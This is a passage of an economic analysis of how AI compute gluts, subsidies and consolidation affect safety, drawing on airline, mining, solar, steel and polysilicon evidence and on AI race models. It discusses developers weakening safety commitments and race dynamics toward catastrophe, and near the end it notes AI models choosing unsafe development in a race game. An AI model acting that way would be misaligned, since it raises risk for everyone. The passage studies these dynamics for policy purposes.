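Evidence on thin profits comes mostly from older industries. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied accidents at 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Accidents can reduce profits, so Rose compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. The comparison controlled for each airline's experience, the length of its flights and whether it flew abroad or in Alaska. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

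Accidents are rare, so the estimate is imprecise, but it becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline only with itself in other years. This makes it unlikely that good management alone explains the link between high profits and safe flights. The link was strongest among the smaller airlines, where the same rise in margin went with roughly 14% to 19% fewer accidents. The largest airlines showed no clear link. Rose suggests that they may have had easier access to money, or that the aviation regulator may have watched them more closely.

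Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University (BYU) found a different pattern in 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. BYU reports that accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its profit target, which Madsen based on the airline's recent performance. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% by which profits were above or below the target. Madsen thinks people take more risks when a goal is within reach, even if they do not realise it. If so, a developer about to break even could be more dangerous than one with heavy losses.

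Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied injuries in American workplaces from 2002 to 2009. They first tracked how injuries at each workplace changed as its parent company's debt changed. When debt rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies typically differ), injuries were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher.

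Debt may rise for reasons that also affect safety, so they then examined three events that changed some companies' cash flow but not others': a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis in 2007–08, and large swings in the price of oil. Together, the results imply that an increase in cash flow of one standard deviation reduces injuries by about 8% to 12%. Each event affected different companies, so something else is unlikely to explain all three results.

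Later work supports this. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that injuries rise when companies break the terms of their loans and lenders press them to cut costs. An earlier study by Randall Filer and Devra Golbe found that companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that its sample was small, and that a company can make work more dangerous without breaking a rule.

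These studies are about ordinary accidents, which happen often enough for researchers to count. A developer short of money could spend less on preventing rare disasters for years before anyone noticed. But the studies make it plausible that small developers with large debts would be the first to cut safety in a slump.

### Why booms can be dangerous too

More money does not always make a workplace safer. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) examines American metal mines, whose revenue depends on world prices that no single mine controls. When the price of its metal rises, a mine has more money for safety equipment, but stopping work for training or repairs also costs more because each hour of production is worth more.

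The second effect was stronger. A 1% rise in the price of a mine's metal led to 0.15% more injuries and illnesses per full-time worker and 0.13% more violations of safety and health rules. Longer hours and newer workers did not fully explain the increase.

The economists then looked at mines whose owners also mined other metals elsewhere. When the price of one of those other metals rose, the owner had more cash to share among its mines, but an hour of production at the mine being studied was worth no more than before. Injuries at that mine fell. Both a shortage of money and the temptation to keep producing can therefore make a mine more dangerous.

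An AI developer with plenty of investors and too few chips faces much the same temptation to neglect safety as a mine when metal prices are high. Each week of testing delays sales, and chips used for safety experiments can't be used to train the next model. A surplus of chips would reduce that temptation but might leave the developer short of money. The mining results suggest that a slump could improve safety overall, as long as developers have enough cash to get through it.

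### Solar panels during the price war

Solar manufacturers have been through such a slump since 2023, and their panels have got worse in some ways. The laboratory Kiwa PVEL tests panels by exposing them to heat, damp, hail and heavy loads. The share of manufacturers with at least one failure rose from 50% in 2021 to 66% in 2024 and 83% in 2025, according to PV Tech's *Record 83% module test failure in Kiwa PVEL’s 2025 Module Reliability Scorecard* (2025). Kiwa PVEL's *Failures* (2026) puts the share at 87%. At 45% of manufacturers, the layers of at least one panel separated or bubbled, three times the share a year earlier. Bubbles at the edge of a panel can weaken its electrical insulation and eventually cause a fire.

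Tristan Erion-Lorico, the laboratory's head of sales and marketing, thinks manufacturers are cutting costs because they sell at a loss. In PV Tech's *Module quality is suffering as PV producers cut costs* (2025), he describes thinner protective layers and faster production, but says linking the failures to losses is speculation. He also has a commercial interest in persuading buyers that panels need testing.

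The failure rates are hard to interpret. A manufacturer that submits more designs has more chances to fail. In 2026, 61% of the material combinations the laboratory tested had a failure. If each combination had the same chance of failing, a manufacturer that submitted two would have an 85% chance of at least one failure, close to the 87% reported. The rate per combination rose only from 59% to 61% in the last year. Manufacturers also choose whether to take part, and the laboratory does not disclose how many do.

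Part of the deterioration began before the price war. A second laboratory, RETC, scores solar panels on performance, and the median score fell from 1.02 in 2020 to 0.986 in 2024, according to PV Tech's *Damp heat and UVID show highest ‘red flag’ rates* (2026). Panels were profitable for much of that period.

Panels have improved in other ways. TaiyangNews' *PVEL Scorecard 2026* (2026) explains that newer designs with glass on both sides keep out moisture and lose less power in several tests. Erion-Lorico also attributes some defects to the learning period at new factories. Quality problems also occur in the American market, where trade barriers keep prices high. Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *Navigating the quality challenges of US module procurement*, describes variable quality there as new suppliers compete for lucrative sales.

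The price war probably made some panels less safe, though it is unclear how many. Manufacturers kept improving what customers could easily measure, such as power output, but saved money on frames and insulation, where faults may take years to appear. AI developers could make similar savings if they lost money for long enough. Customers can see within hours whether a new model writes better software, but not how thoroughly its developer has tested it for dangerous behaviour.

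### Why AI developers changed their commitments

Two leading AI developers have already weakened their safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on which safeguards dangerous capabilities require. OpenAI may now adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

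Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping a promise, in place since 2023, to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its competitors did. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that such promises made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

Neither company was short of money. OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round two weeks before its revision, and Anthropic raised $30 billion in the month it changed its policy. Anthropic's revenue was growing fast, and chips were scarce. Both companies also linked their changes to rivals. OpenAI's clause applies only if another developer acts first, and Kaplan gave competition as the reason for Anthropic's decision.

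But rivalry and money are hard to separate completely. A developer that pauses may lose the investors who pay for its next model. Aaronson wrote of a similar fear, that companies might drop safeguards to attract capital. Subsidies could therefore improve safety by making a developer less dependent on impatient investors, or reduce it by paying for another rival.

Written commitments also differ from what companies do. According to Gan, Anthropic told investors in 2026 that it had delayed releases and limited access to new models so that safety measures could keep up. A company can take such steps without having committed to them, and it can also break a written commitment while leaving the text unchanged.

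Figures on safety spending would be better evidence, but very few exist. Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. The company relied on approximate labels and does not normally plan its compute by individual task. Its compute and infrastructure cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter. If the week was typical, and all of that spending except the part used to serve paying customers counts as research, safety compute cost Anthropic about $240 million that quarter, or roughly 3% of its revenue. This excludes safety researchers' salaries. Because the 6% estimate covers a single week, it cannot show whether the share is rising or falling.

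OpenAI's record shows why a share of compute is hard to guarantee. In 2023 it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned that month and said the team had been struggling to get compute. OpenAI had plenty of money at the time but was growing quickly, so the team was losing an internal competition for scarce chips, and cheaper compute might have helped it.

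No leading AI developer has been through a long slump, so nobody yet knows how one behaves when money runs short. If chips become plentiful and investors more cautious, the two explanations imply different outcomes. Developers that cut safety work because of the boom should be able to spare more chips for it, while those that have to save money may cut it again, especially if they are small and in debt.

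### Buyers, insurers and courts

Safety can also be profitable. Airlines that avoid accidents can pay lower insurance premiums and charge more for tickets. Cohn and Wardlaw find that an injury rate one standard deviation higher is associated with a 6.1% lower company value, although bad management may cause both. Nineteen Indian solar manufacturers now pay for Kiwa PVEL's tests, many of them to show Indian customers that their panels are reliable.

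AI developers have similar reasons to be careful. A bank will not give an AI system access to customers' accounts if it might leak their data or move money by mistake. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were fast but dangerous. In their model, buyers' demand for safety makes *θ* low or even negative, and cheap compute then improves safety. A price war might encourage developers to compete on reliability, because offering a more reliable system would be one of the few ways left to charge more.

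Courts can add to the pressure. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. It had other reasons to act, including criticism from the public and regulators, but the case gave it a clear financial reason to protect young users.

Insurers have so far done less to encourage safety. They can reward it by charging careful companies less, as they do with airlines, but this requires records of past losses, and there are few for AI. In 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. A company without cover has to bear its own losses, which gives it a reason to be careful, but it gets no discount for having better safeguards than its competitors.

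All these incentives are weakest for the largest disasters. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. Preventing that harm is worth $10 billion to society on average. But the developer can lose no more than it is worth, so prevention is worth only $100 million to its shareholders. If a price war cuts the developer's value to $1 billion, prevention is worth only $10 million to them, even if the developer still has plenty of cash. Customers may not press for prevention either, because most of the victims could be people who never used the product.

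Regulation may be why Rose found no clear link between profits and accidents at the largest airlines. An airline losing money must meet the same maintenance rules as a profitable one, and inspectors can ground its aircraft. Similar rules for AI would matter most in a price war, when a developer that pays for careful testing has to compete with others that skip it.

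## Whether weak suppliers close or merge

A price war should end when the weakest suppliers leave and the rest can charge enough to cover their costs. China's polysilicon producers have lost money for almost three years, yet they still have more than twice the capacity they use. Some have tried to merge, but merged companies can keep all their plants running. A bankrupt company's plant can also reopen under a new owner. If AI compute ends up in surplus, the length of the slump will depend on how much capacity shuts, which can't be inferred from the number of surviving companies.

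### Why each supplier waits for another to close

When one plant closes, the others can charge more, so every owner would like someone else to close first. Suppose two identical plants each lose $10 million a month, and the survivor will be worth $200 million. Staying open for another month is worthwhile only if the other plant has at least a 5% chance of closing that month. When neither owner can do better by changing plans, each plant has exactly that 5% chance, and the first closure takes about ten months on average. If the state covers half the losses, each owner loses $5 million a month, the chance falls to 2.5% and the average wait doubles to 20 months.

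The wait can disappear if the plants differ in size and each owner knows how long the other can last. Ghemawat and Nalebuff's *Exit* (1985) shows that when costs per unit are equal and demand is shrinking, the largest firm leaves first. For example, a large plant might make 30 units a year and a small one 20. Neither can run below full output. Each unit costs $40 to make, and an owner who closes saves all of that cost. In the first year, the price is $100 minus $1 for each unit sold, and the $100 falls by $2 every year after that.

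If both plants stay open, they cover their costs until year 5. If only one stays open, the large plant could last until year 15 and the small one until year 20. The small plant's owner will therefore accept losses shortly before year 15, because five profitable years will follow once the large plant has closed. The large plant's owner knows this and would rather close a little earlier. But then the small plant's profitable years also start earlier, so its owner will accept losses from an earlier date too. The same reasoning applies back to year 5, so the large plant closes then.

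| Subsidy | First closure | Plant that closes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Year 5 | Large |
| $15 a unit for the large plant | Year 5 | Small |
| $15 a unit for both plants | Year 12.5 | Large |

A subsidy from one government changes which plant closes, so the larger of the two stays open. If both governments pay subsidies, the first closure comes seven and a half years later.

*The Devolution of Declining Industries* (Ghemawat and Nalebuff, 1990) models firms that can cut capacity gradually. Large firms cut first, until they are the size of their smaller rivals, because a firm that sells more gains more from the higher price that follows a cut. This version fits compute better, since an owner can switch off some chips and keep the rest running.

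However, small plants often have higher costs, which can reverse the order. Lieberman (1990), in *Exit from Declining Industries*, examined 30 chemical products and found that small plants closed more often and that most of the firms that left were small. But among plants of the same size, those owned by large firms with several plants were more likely to close. A merger might therefore lead to closures later, even if it removes no capacity at first.

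### What bankruptcy leaves running

Bankruptcy can clear a company's debts or replace its owner, but the equipment often survives. Core Scientific, an American company that ran data centres for mining bitcoin, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022. It kept its machines running while it renegotiated its debts, and left bankruptcy in January 2024. It then converted several sites to AI and rented them to CoreWeave. Its buildings and power connections were worth more to AI companies than to bitcoin miners, so bankruptcy helped move capacity to a more valuable use.

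Chinese shipyards have also reopened after long closures. At least seven inactive yards have reopened or are reopening, according to data from the shipbroker BRS cited in Naftemporiki's *Chinese shipyards’ aggressive production expansion in 2025*. A yard that stops work in a slump can therefore return when prices recover. A closed data centre could do the same if its power connection were still in place, though it would probably need new chips.

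### State-arranged mergers in ships and steel

China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC) spun off its northern yards in 1999 as a separate state company, CSIC. CSSC took control of CSIC again in 2019 and finished absorbing it in September 2025. According to The Maritime Executive's *After Six Years, CSSC Completes its Megamerger With CSIC* (2025), CSSC hoped to coordinate its yards, buy supplies more cheaply and "regulate competition within the same industry". Marine Link's *Top Chinese Yards Finalize Merger* (2025) puts the combined order book at more than 530 vessels, about 17% of the world market.

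Capacity rose around the time of the merger. Chinese yards increased their output from 48 million to 53 million deadweight tons in 2025, and more than a dozen were expanding. Hudong-Zhonghua, a CSSC yard, moved to a new site where it can build more gas carriers. Private yards were growing too and orders were plentiful, so the merger did not cause this expansion, but it did not remove a surplus either. Beijing had already favoured state-owned yards in the White List that followed the 2008 slump.

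Closures have been heavier in other countries. The OECD (2026) reports that the number of active commercial shipyards in the United States has fallen by more than 70% since 1975. Chinese subsidies cannot explain the whole decline, because much of it came before China became a major shipbuilder.

The state-owned steelmakers Baosteel and Wuhan Iron and Steel merged in 2016 to form Baowu. Steel Market Update's *International Steel Mills* (2016) reported that Baosteel planned to close 12.2 million tonnes of capacity and Wuhan another 4.4 million. Analysts doubted that output would fall, because both companies had recently built more efficient plants. Baowu later acquired other steelmakers, and in 2020 it produced its 100 millionth tonne of the year, according to The Wire China's *Can Beijing bear to let its prized steel industry shrink*. Much of that growth came from acquisitions, so Baowu's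 output is a poor measure of national capacity.

*The Geography of Market Power* (Brandt, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether China's steel mergers made the industry work better. In its model, buyers choose between steelworks by price, quality and distance, and merged firms set prices for all their plants together. In the simulations, the best mergers are between firms in the same region, with the most efficient firm in charge. Costs then fall by 12.5% and prices by 4%, and the total gain to producers and customers is 24%.

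Steel mergers between 2018 and 2024 achieved less than a quarter of the possible gain. Prices did not fall and margins rose, so most of the benefit went to steelmakers. Large firms usually took over smaller ones, whether or not the larger firm was more efficient. Private firms, which on average have lower costs, often cannot buy state-owned ones, and provincial governments resist deals that might move production elsewhere. The estimate of the possible gain assumes that a new owner can make a badly run plant more efficient. The rise in margins is still a warning for any government that plans to combine its struggling data centres into a national champion.

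### Paying polysilicon plants to close

Paid closure gives owners a reason to stop waiting for others to close first, because those who stay compensate those who leave. Governments can also pay. From 2016 China's central government set aside 100 billion yuan to help steel and coal workers who lost their jobs, and by the end of 2018 it had reported closing more than 150 million tonnes of steel capacity. Some of that capacity was already idle, but the reduction was much larger than any merger produced.

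Polysilicon producers tried to arrange something similar themselves. In December 2025 they set up a company in Beijing with 3 billion yuan of capital and nine polysilicon makers among its shareholders, according to Caixin's *Major Chinese Polysilicon-Makers Band Together to Curb Overcapacity* (2025). pv magazine's *China’s competition regulator halts $7 billion plan to consolidate polysilicon industry* (2026) describes a plan to raise about 50 billion yuan to buy and idle roughly a third of the industry. The six largest producers had nearly 2.5 million tonnes of annual capacity, and the rest had 700,000 tonnes.

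A third of that total is about 1.07 million tonnes, so the plan would have cost about 47,000 yuan per tonne of annual capacity removed. Producers made about 890,000 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, or 1.19 million tonnes a year. At that rate, if the closures had raised the price by 10 yuan a kilogram, the surviving producers would have recovered the 50 billion yuan from their customers in a little over four years. But any producer that stayed out of the plan would have received the higher price without helping to fund the closures.

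The closures would also have left a large surplus. The industry uses about 37% of its capacity at the 2026 rate of production, and closing a third of the plants would have raised this only to 56%. The remaining producers would probably have had to limit output to keep prices up, and the competition regulator objected to that kind of coordination.

According to pv magazine's sources, the regulator called in the producers and their trade association on 6 January 2026. It told them their joint measures had raised prices and amounted to controlling output and dividing the market by how much capital each firm put in. It banned agreements on prices, production and capacity, and the association stopped its monthly coordination meetings. Polysilicon futures fell by 9% on 8 January and by another 8% the next day. An industry source quoted in OPIS's *China Solar Faces Regulatory Reset With Halt to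 Coordinated Controls* thought the intervention could force the producers to suspend the plan.

In September the same regulator approved, without conditions, a plan by Tongwei, the largest producer, to buy its competitor Lihao. The purchase would give Tongwei about a third of national capacity. 金融界's *市场监管总局无条件批准通威收购丽豪清能股权案* (2026) explains that the regulator saw little threat to competition because the market had ample capacity and many producers. A surplus thus makes a merger easier to approve, but the merged company keeps its market share after the surplus has gone. Bernreuter Research's *News on acquisition* warns that the deal promotes an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers.

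The purchase would not by itself close any capacity, and Lihao was still building another 100,000 tonnes. According to Tongwei's filing of 2 November 2026, the parties were still negotiating. In the same filing, Tongwei cut the price of the shares it would issue to pay for Lihao from 15.20 yuan to 9.12 yuan. Tongwei's chairman, Liu Hanyuan, argues in 邱 (2026), *通威集团刘汉元*, that the industry should keep its good capacity and concentrate it under fewer owners.

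Producers are meanwhile talking about output again. Eight of them met in Hangzhou on 11 October to discuss production cuts and sales below cost, according to *Chinese polysilicon producers weigh price floor, output cuts amid oversupply* (2026). Lü Jinbiao, who advises the solar industry association, does not expect many closures. In an interview by 蔡 (2026), *对话中国光伏行业协会咨询专家吕锦标*, he says the latest expansion added more than 3 million tonnes of equally modern capacity, so the new energy limits will eliminate little of it. He adds that banks are patient because they believe in the industry's future. No plant is obviously the weakest, as in the example with two identical plants.

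Lü wants every producer to run at about half capacity until demand catches up, and would consider the slump over when plants run at about 70% of capacity. Reaching that level from 2026 would require demand to grow by almost 90%. At 10% a year, this would take more than six years, about as long as an AI server lasts.

### Chip makers

AI has three layers of suppliers (chip makers, compute owners and model developers), and weakness in one need not spread to the others. Some companies, such as Google, work in all three.

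The largest American rescue so far was of Intel, which designs processors and runs factories that it hopes will make chips for other companies. Intel lost almost $19 billion in 2024. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised Intel as grants. The government also received the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority control of its factories. When the share price is above $20, this penalises Intel for leaving chip manufacturing. It is a clear example of a state discouraging exit, though Intel makes few of the chips used to train AI models.

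A privately funded deal removed a competitor to Nvidia in December 2025. Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and hired its founder and other leaders, reportedly for $20 billion. Groq still exists and rents out computing, but Nvidia now has much of the expertise behind Groq's chips.

China still has many chip designers. Hygon, which makes processors and AI chips, and Sugon, a state-linked server maker, announced a merger in May 2025 but dropped it in December. Also in December, Moore Threads and MetaX, two loss-making GPU designers, raised money by listing their shares in Shanghai. Export controls protect these companies from competition with Nvidia, and cheap electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips makes their products more attractive. China is also short of advanced chips, so even a weak designer can find customers if it can get its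 chips manufactured. A surplus of data centres in China would therefore not necessarily force any of these designers to close.

### Owners of rented compute

Compute owners have mostly merged to grow, and none of the three deals described here was a way to shut surplus data centres. CoreWeave agreed in July 2025 to buy Core Scientific for about $9 billion in shares, but Core Scientific's shareholders voted the deal down in October because they wanted a higher price. The same month, a group including Nvidia, the investment company BlackRock and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, agreed to pay $40 billion for Aligned Data Centers. In January 2026 Voltage Park, a GPU rental company, merged with Lightning AI, which makes software for AI developers.

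The American investment firm Bain Capital agreed in September 2025 to sell its Chinese data centres, which mainly serve ByteDance, to a Chinese group for about $4 billion. The buyers wanted busy sites with a large customer. Many county computing centres are not busy and have no large customer, so they have little to offer a buyer except their buildings and power connections. The clearest exits from the Chinese market came before construction, when developers and local governments cancelled more than 100 projects.

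American compute owners receive state tax relief, but the federal government has rejected rescuing AI companies. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that Washington might guarantee loans for chips and data centres, then withdrew the suggestion. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI at the time, responded that there would be no federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. That promise will be harder to keep if several large developers and their lenders get into trouble at the same time.

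### Model developers

A model developer can stop building frontier models without closing. 01.AI, a Chinese start-up founded by the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee, stopped training its largest models in early 2025 and turned to business applications. Baichuan, another Chinese start-up, concentrated on medicine. Both still had products to sell, but China had two fewer companies trying to build the most capable models.

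Their competitor Zhipu kept competing with public help. It lost about 3 billion yuan in 2024, and in March 2025 it raised 1.8 billion yuan from investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Private investors also bought shares, so Zhipu might have survived without the cities' money. But the three cities now have a financial reason to help if it runs short of cash.

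In the United States, SpaceX bought xAI, an AI developer with very large costs, in February 2026. SpaceX was the richer company, and Elon Musk controlled both. xAI had built the Colossus 1 data centre to train its own models, but the data centre stayed in use because Anthropic, a competitor, rented it.

### Why compute can have many owners

Small compute owners can survive because serving fewer customers takes fewer chips, which are their main cost, and because some hospitals and ministries need their data kept nearby. A frontier developer, by contrast, has to pay for research and training before it has any customers, and these costs are the same however many customers it gets.

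Suppose frontier developers together earn $30 billion a year after the cost of running their models, and each must spend $6 billion a year on developing new ones. The market can then support five equal developers. If development costs double to $12 billion, or a price war halves the $30 billion, it can support only two. If cheaper compute instead cuts development costs to $5 billion without lowering what customers pay, a sixth developer can survive.

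National programmes mostly support one layer of the industry, such as data centres or model developers. The EU's promise to buy computing time from its gigafactories would help their owners through a slump, but it would help Mistral only if Mistral rented there at a good price. The Japanese government is paying for both Noetra's chips and its research. If Noetra's robot model fails, the government may keep funding the developer to justify the data centre, even though the chips could be rented to others.

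When an AI developer closes, it hands back its rented chips. This can lower rents, which hurts compute owners but makes it cheaper for the remaining developers to continue.

### Fewer suppliers, higher prices and simpler regulation

Consolidation raises prices even if the remaining suppliers never discuss them. In the earlier example, the price without subsidies was $60 with two exporters. It would be $50 with five identical sellers and $55 with three. In a price war, some of that increase is necessary, because suppliers that never cover their full cost will not replace their equipment. The danger is that prices keep rising once suppliers cover that cost, as margins did in Chinese steel.

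The survivors also gain power over who can use AI and for what. Small developers depend on the chip makers and cloud companies that supply them, some of which sell competing models. If only two frontier developers remained, a company or government that objected to one developer's terms would have only one alternative.

If closures and mergers leave fewer developers, a regulator can inspect each one more thoroughly, and agreements between them are easier to check. Going from five developers to three reduces the number of pairs that may suspect each other of cheating from ten to three. But a regulator may hesitate to punish a company that the country cannot do without. A government that owns shares in a developer has another reason to be lenient, because a fine or a delayed release would reduce the value of its investment.

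With five frontier developers and hundreds of compute owners, a government can supervise the training of the most capable models without dealing with most of the data centres. A rule requiring every compute owner to identify its customers would be much harder to enforce, though enforcement would become easier if small owners closed.

### How to tell whether states are blocking closure

A rescued supplier may still be viable. A sound company can fail because lenders panic, and chips that earn more than they cost to run are worth running no matter who owns them. It is easier to tell whether a supplier is viable when its chips wear out or become obsolete. If rents have never covered the full cost and the state still pays for replacements, it is keeping open a site that a private owner would abandon.

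| Event | Evidence that the state is blocking closure |
|---|---|
| A state bank renews a loan to a data centre that is mostly idle | Strong if the bank asks for no cut in capacity |
| A government buys a bankrupt site | Weak if it moves the chips to where customers want them, strong if it refills the site without customers |
| Officials merge a failing compute owner with a healthy one | Strong if every site stays open despite low use |
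| A government funds a developer that is losing customers | Weak if private investors put in money on the same terms |
| Support ends if the company closes or sells its plant | Strong, as with Intel's factories |

Single cases can mislead, because governments tend to support the sites they consider most useful. A fairer test would repeat the comparison suggested earlier for idle Chinese centres, this time looking at closures, and would also match supported and unsupported sites by the share of hours they sell at full price. If 20% of the unsupported centres closed within two years but only 5% of the supported ones did, public money would probably explain the difference.

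China will provide the first large set of cases. If the chips in the centres built during its 2023–24 boom last six years, their owners will have to decide around 2029 and 2030 whether to replace them. Noetra's owners will not face that decision until about 2034.

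## Whether subsidies make the race between AI developers faster

AI developers are racing if they move faster than they would choose to under a rule that bound them all. Fast progress alone does not show a race, because they might choose to go just as fast if they decided together. There are signs that they would choose to go slower. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect companies already in the lead.

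Subsidies can speed up development by giving existing developers more chips. They can also change the competition between developers, for instance by funding a new one. Judging by the available models, the second effect could be much larger.

### Why developers take risks to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety precautions, so a team can win by being more capable or less careful. The team with the highest score builds its AI, and the fewer precautions it has taken, the more likely that AI is to cause a disaster.

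Suppose each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, no team knows its own, and every team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The risk of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If two teams mind each other's success only half as much, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. So more teams and more hostility both make the race more dangerous, although extra teams can lower the risk in some cases where each team knows only its own capability.

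### Eighteen months or 69

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much slower development would be under a common rule. The paper takes the scenario from Gan's work on safety compute, with 18 months of development at full speed and a 75% risk of catastrophe, and adds competition between three developers. Each spends 5% of its compute on safety and divides the rest between capability research and customers. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three.

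One developer wins a commercial leadership prize worth half the industry's value. Finishing early improves a developer's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. A developer that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance.

Suppose one of the three developers considers taking a month longer. It would lose about 2.5% of its expected payoff because it would be less likely to win the prize, and another 0.25% because its profits would arrive later. The delay would make everyone safer, but only by a third as much as if all three waited. The developer would therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three would cut the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by at least 0.083. If a common rule made all three wait, nobody's chance of winning would change, so a cut of 0.0025 would be enough.

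| Arrangement | Compute used for capability research | Months | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 | 81% |

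Competition for the prize explains most of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, but its exact share depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the competition first closes 91% of the gap. Removing it after each developer has to take into account all the danger its own research creates closes only 39%.

One developer can do little alone. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% of compute to 35%. Gan's equations imply that the rivals would then finish in about 20 months instead of 18. The risk would fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as a common rule would achieve. The White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, would not slow the race in this model because it leaves each company free to choose its speed.

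### How the results change with the assumptions

Gan presents these numbers as an illustrative scenario, not a forecast. The strength of competition is set so that three developers would choose to spend half their compute on research. Gan therefore assumes an 18-month race and calculates how slowly the same developers would move if they acted together.

If the race took 36 months instead of 18, development would take 84 months under the common rule. If full speed carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, the common rule would allow more research, and Gan's equations imply that development would take about 48 months. Removing competition first would then close 69% of the gap in risk instead of 91%. If the risk at full speed were below about 12%, developers would put more than half their compute into research even without a prize for speed, because waiting would reduce the risk very little.

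The size of the prize also matters a great deal. If the prize is worth a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, racing developers spend only 8% of their compute on research and the risk drops to 49%.

The effect of adding developers is less certain than the table suggests. The table is based on the assumption that the industry is equally dangerous at a given pace however many developers it has, so each one accounts for less of the danger as others join. If each newcomer adds its own danger instead, a fourth developer would make the others slow down slightly, but the total risk would still rise, at least up to five developers.

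### When developers can respond to each other

In Gan's model, each developer chooses a fixed level of research. Fudenberg and Koh instead model two firms that can change speed at any time. They assume that safety knowledge improves at a steady rate and that a disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability exceeds that knowledge.

In one of their examples, safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, and the firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as a rival's progress lowers them. If the danger from racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster, is below 0.5, the firms cannot keep to a safe pace. If it is above 1, racing forever is not stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival did not. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or a safe pace can last. Each firm then races if it expects the other to race, although both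 would earn more at the safe pace.

Secrecy makes a safe pace harder to maintain. If a firm can hide its progress for long enough, it can build a large lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues find instead that information increases danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions. In their model, each team chooses only once, so it cannot use what it learns to catch and punish cheating. A national project that conceals its progress could therefore make the race worse if developers are trying to keep to a safe pace together, but publishing its progress will not help if they are already determined to race.

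### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, players chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

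The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had always chosen it, and proportionately lower for one who had chosen it less often. A player who finished behind faced no such risk.

Even in the 90% group, a player could gain a lot by choosing unsafe development just once. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose safe development would get 59 points each. If one of them chose unsafe development once, that player would have a 10% chance of losing everything but would otherwise win the whole prize, for an expected score of about 99 points.

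The researchers had predicted that players would make fewer unsafe choices at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. When the race was level and a player had just chosen safe development, that player's odds of making an unsafe choice in the next round were nearly twice as high if the rival had just made an unsafe choice.

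The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen safe development, each step a player was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of an unsafe choice. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant when players' first moves are excluded. After a player had chosen unsafe development and the rival had not, being behind was not associated with more unsafe choices. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

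Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven AI models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Models that chose unsafe development about equally often could respond very differently to their rivals, and a model could recall the rules but lose track of the score. AI players are therefore a poor substitute for a larger experiment with people.

### Support for a new frontier developer

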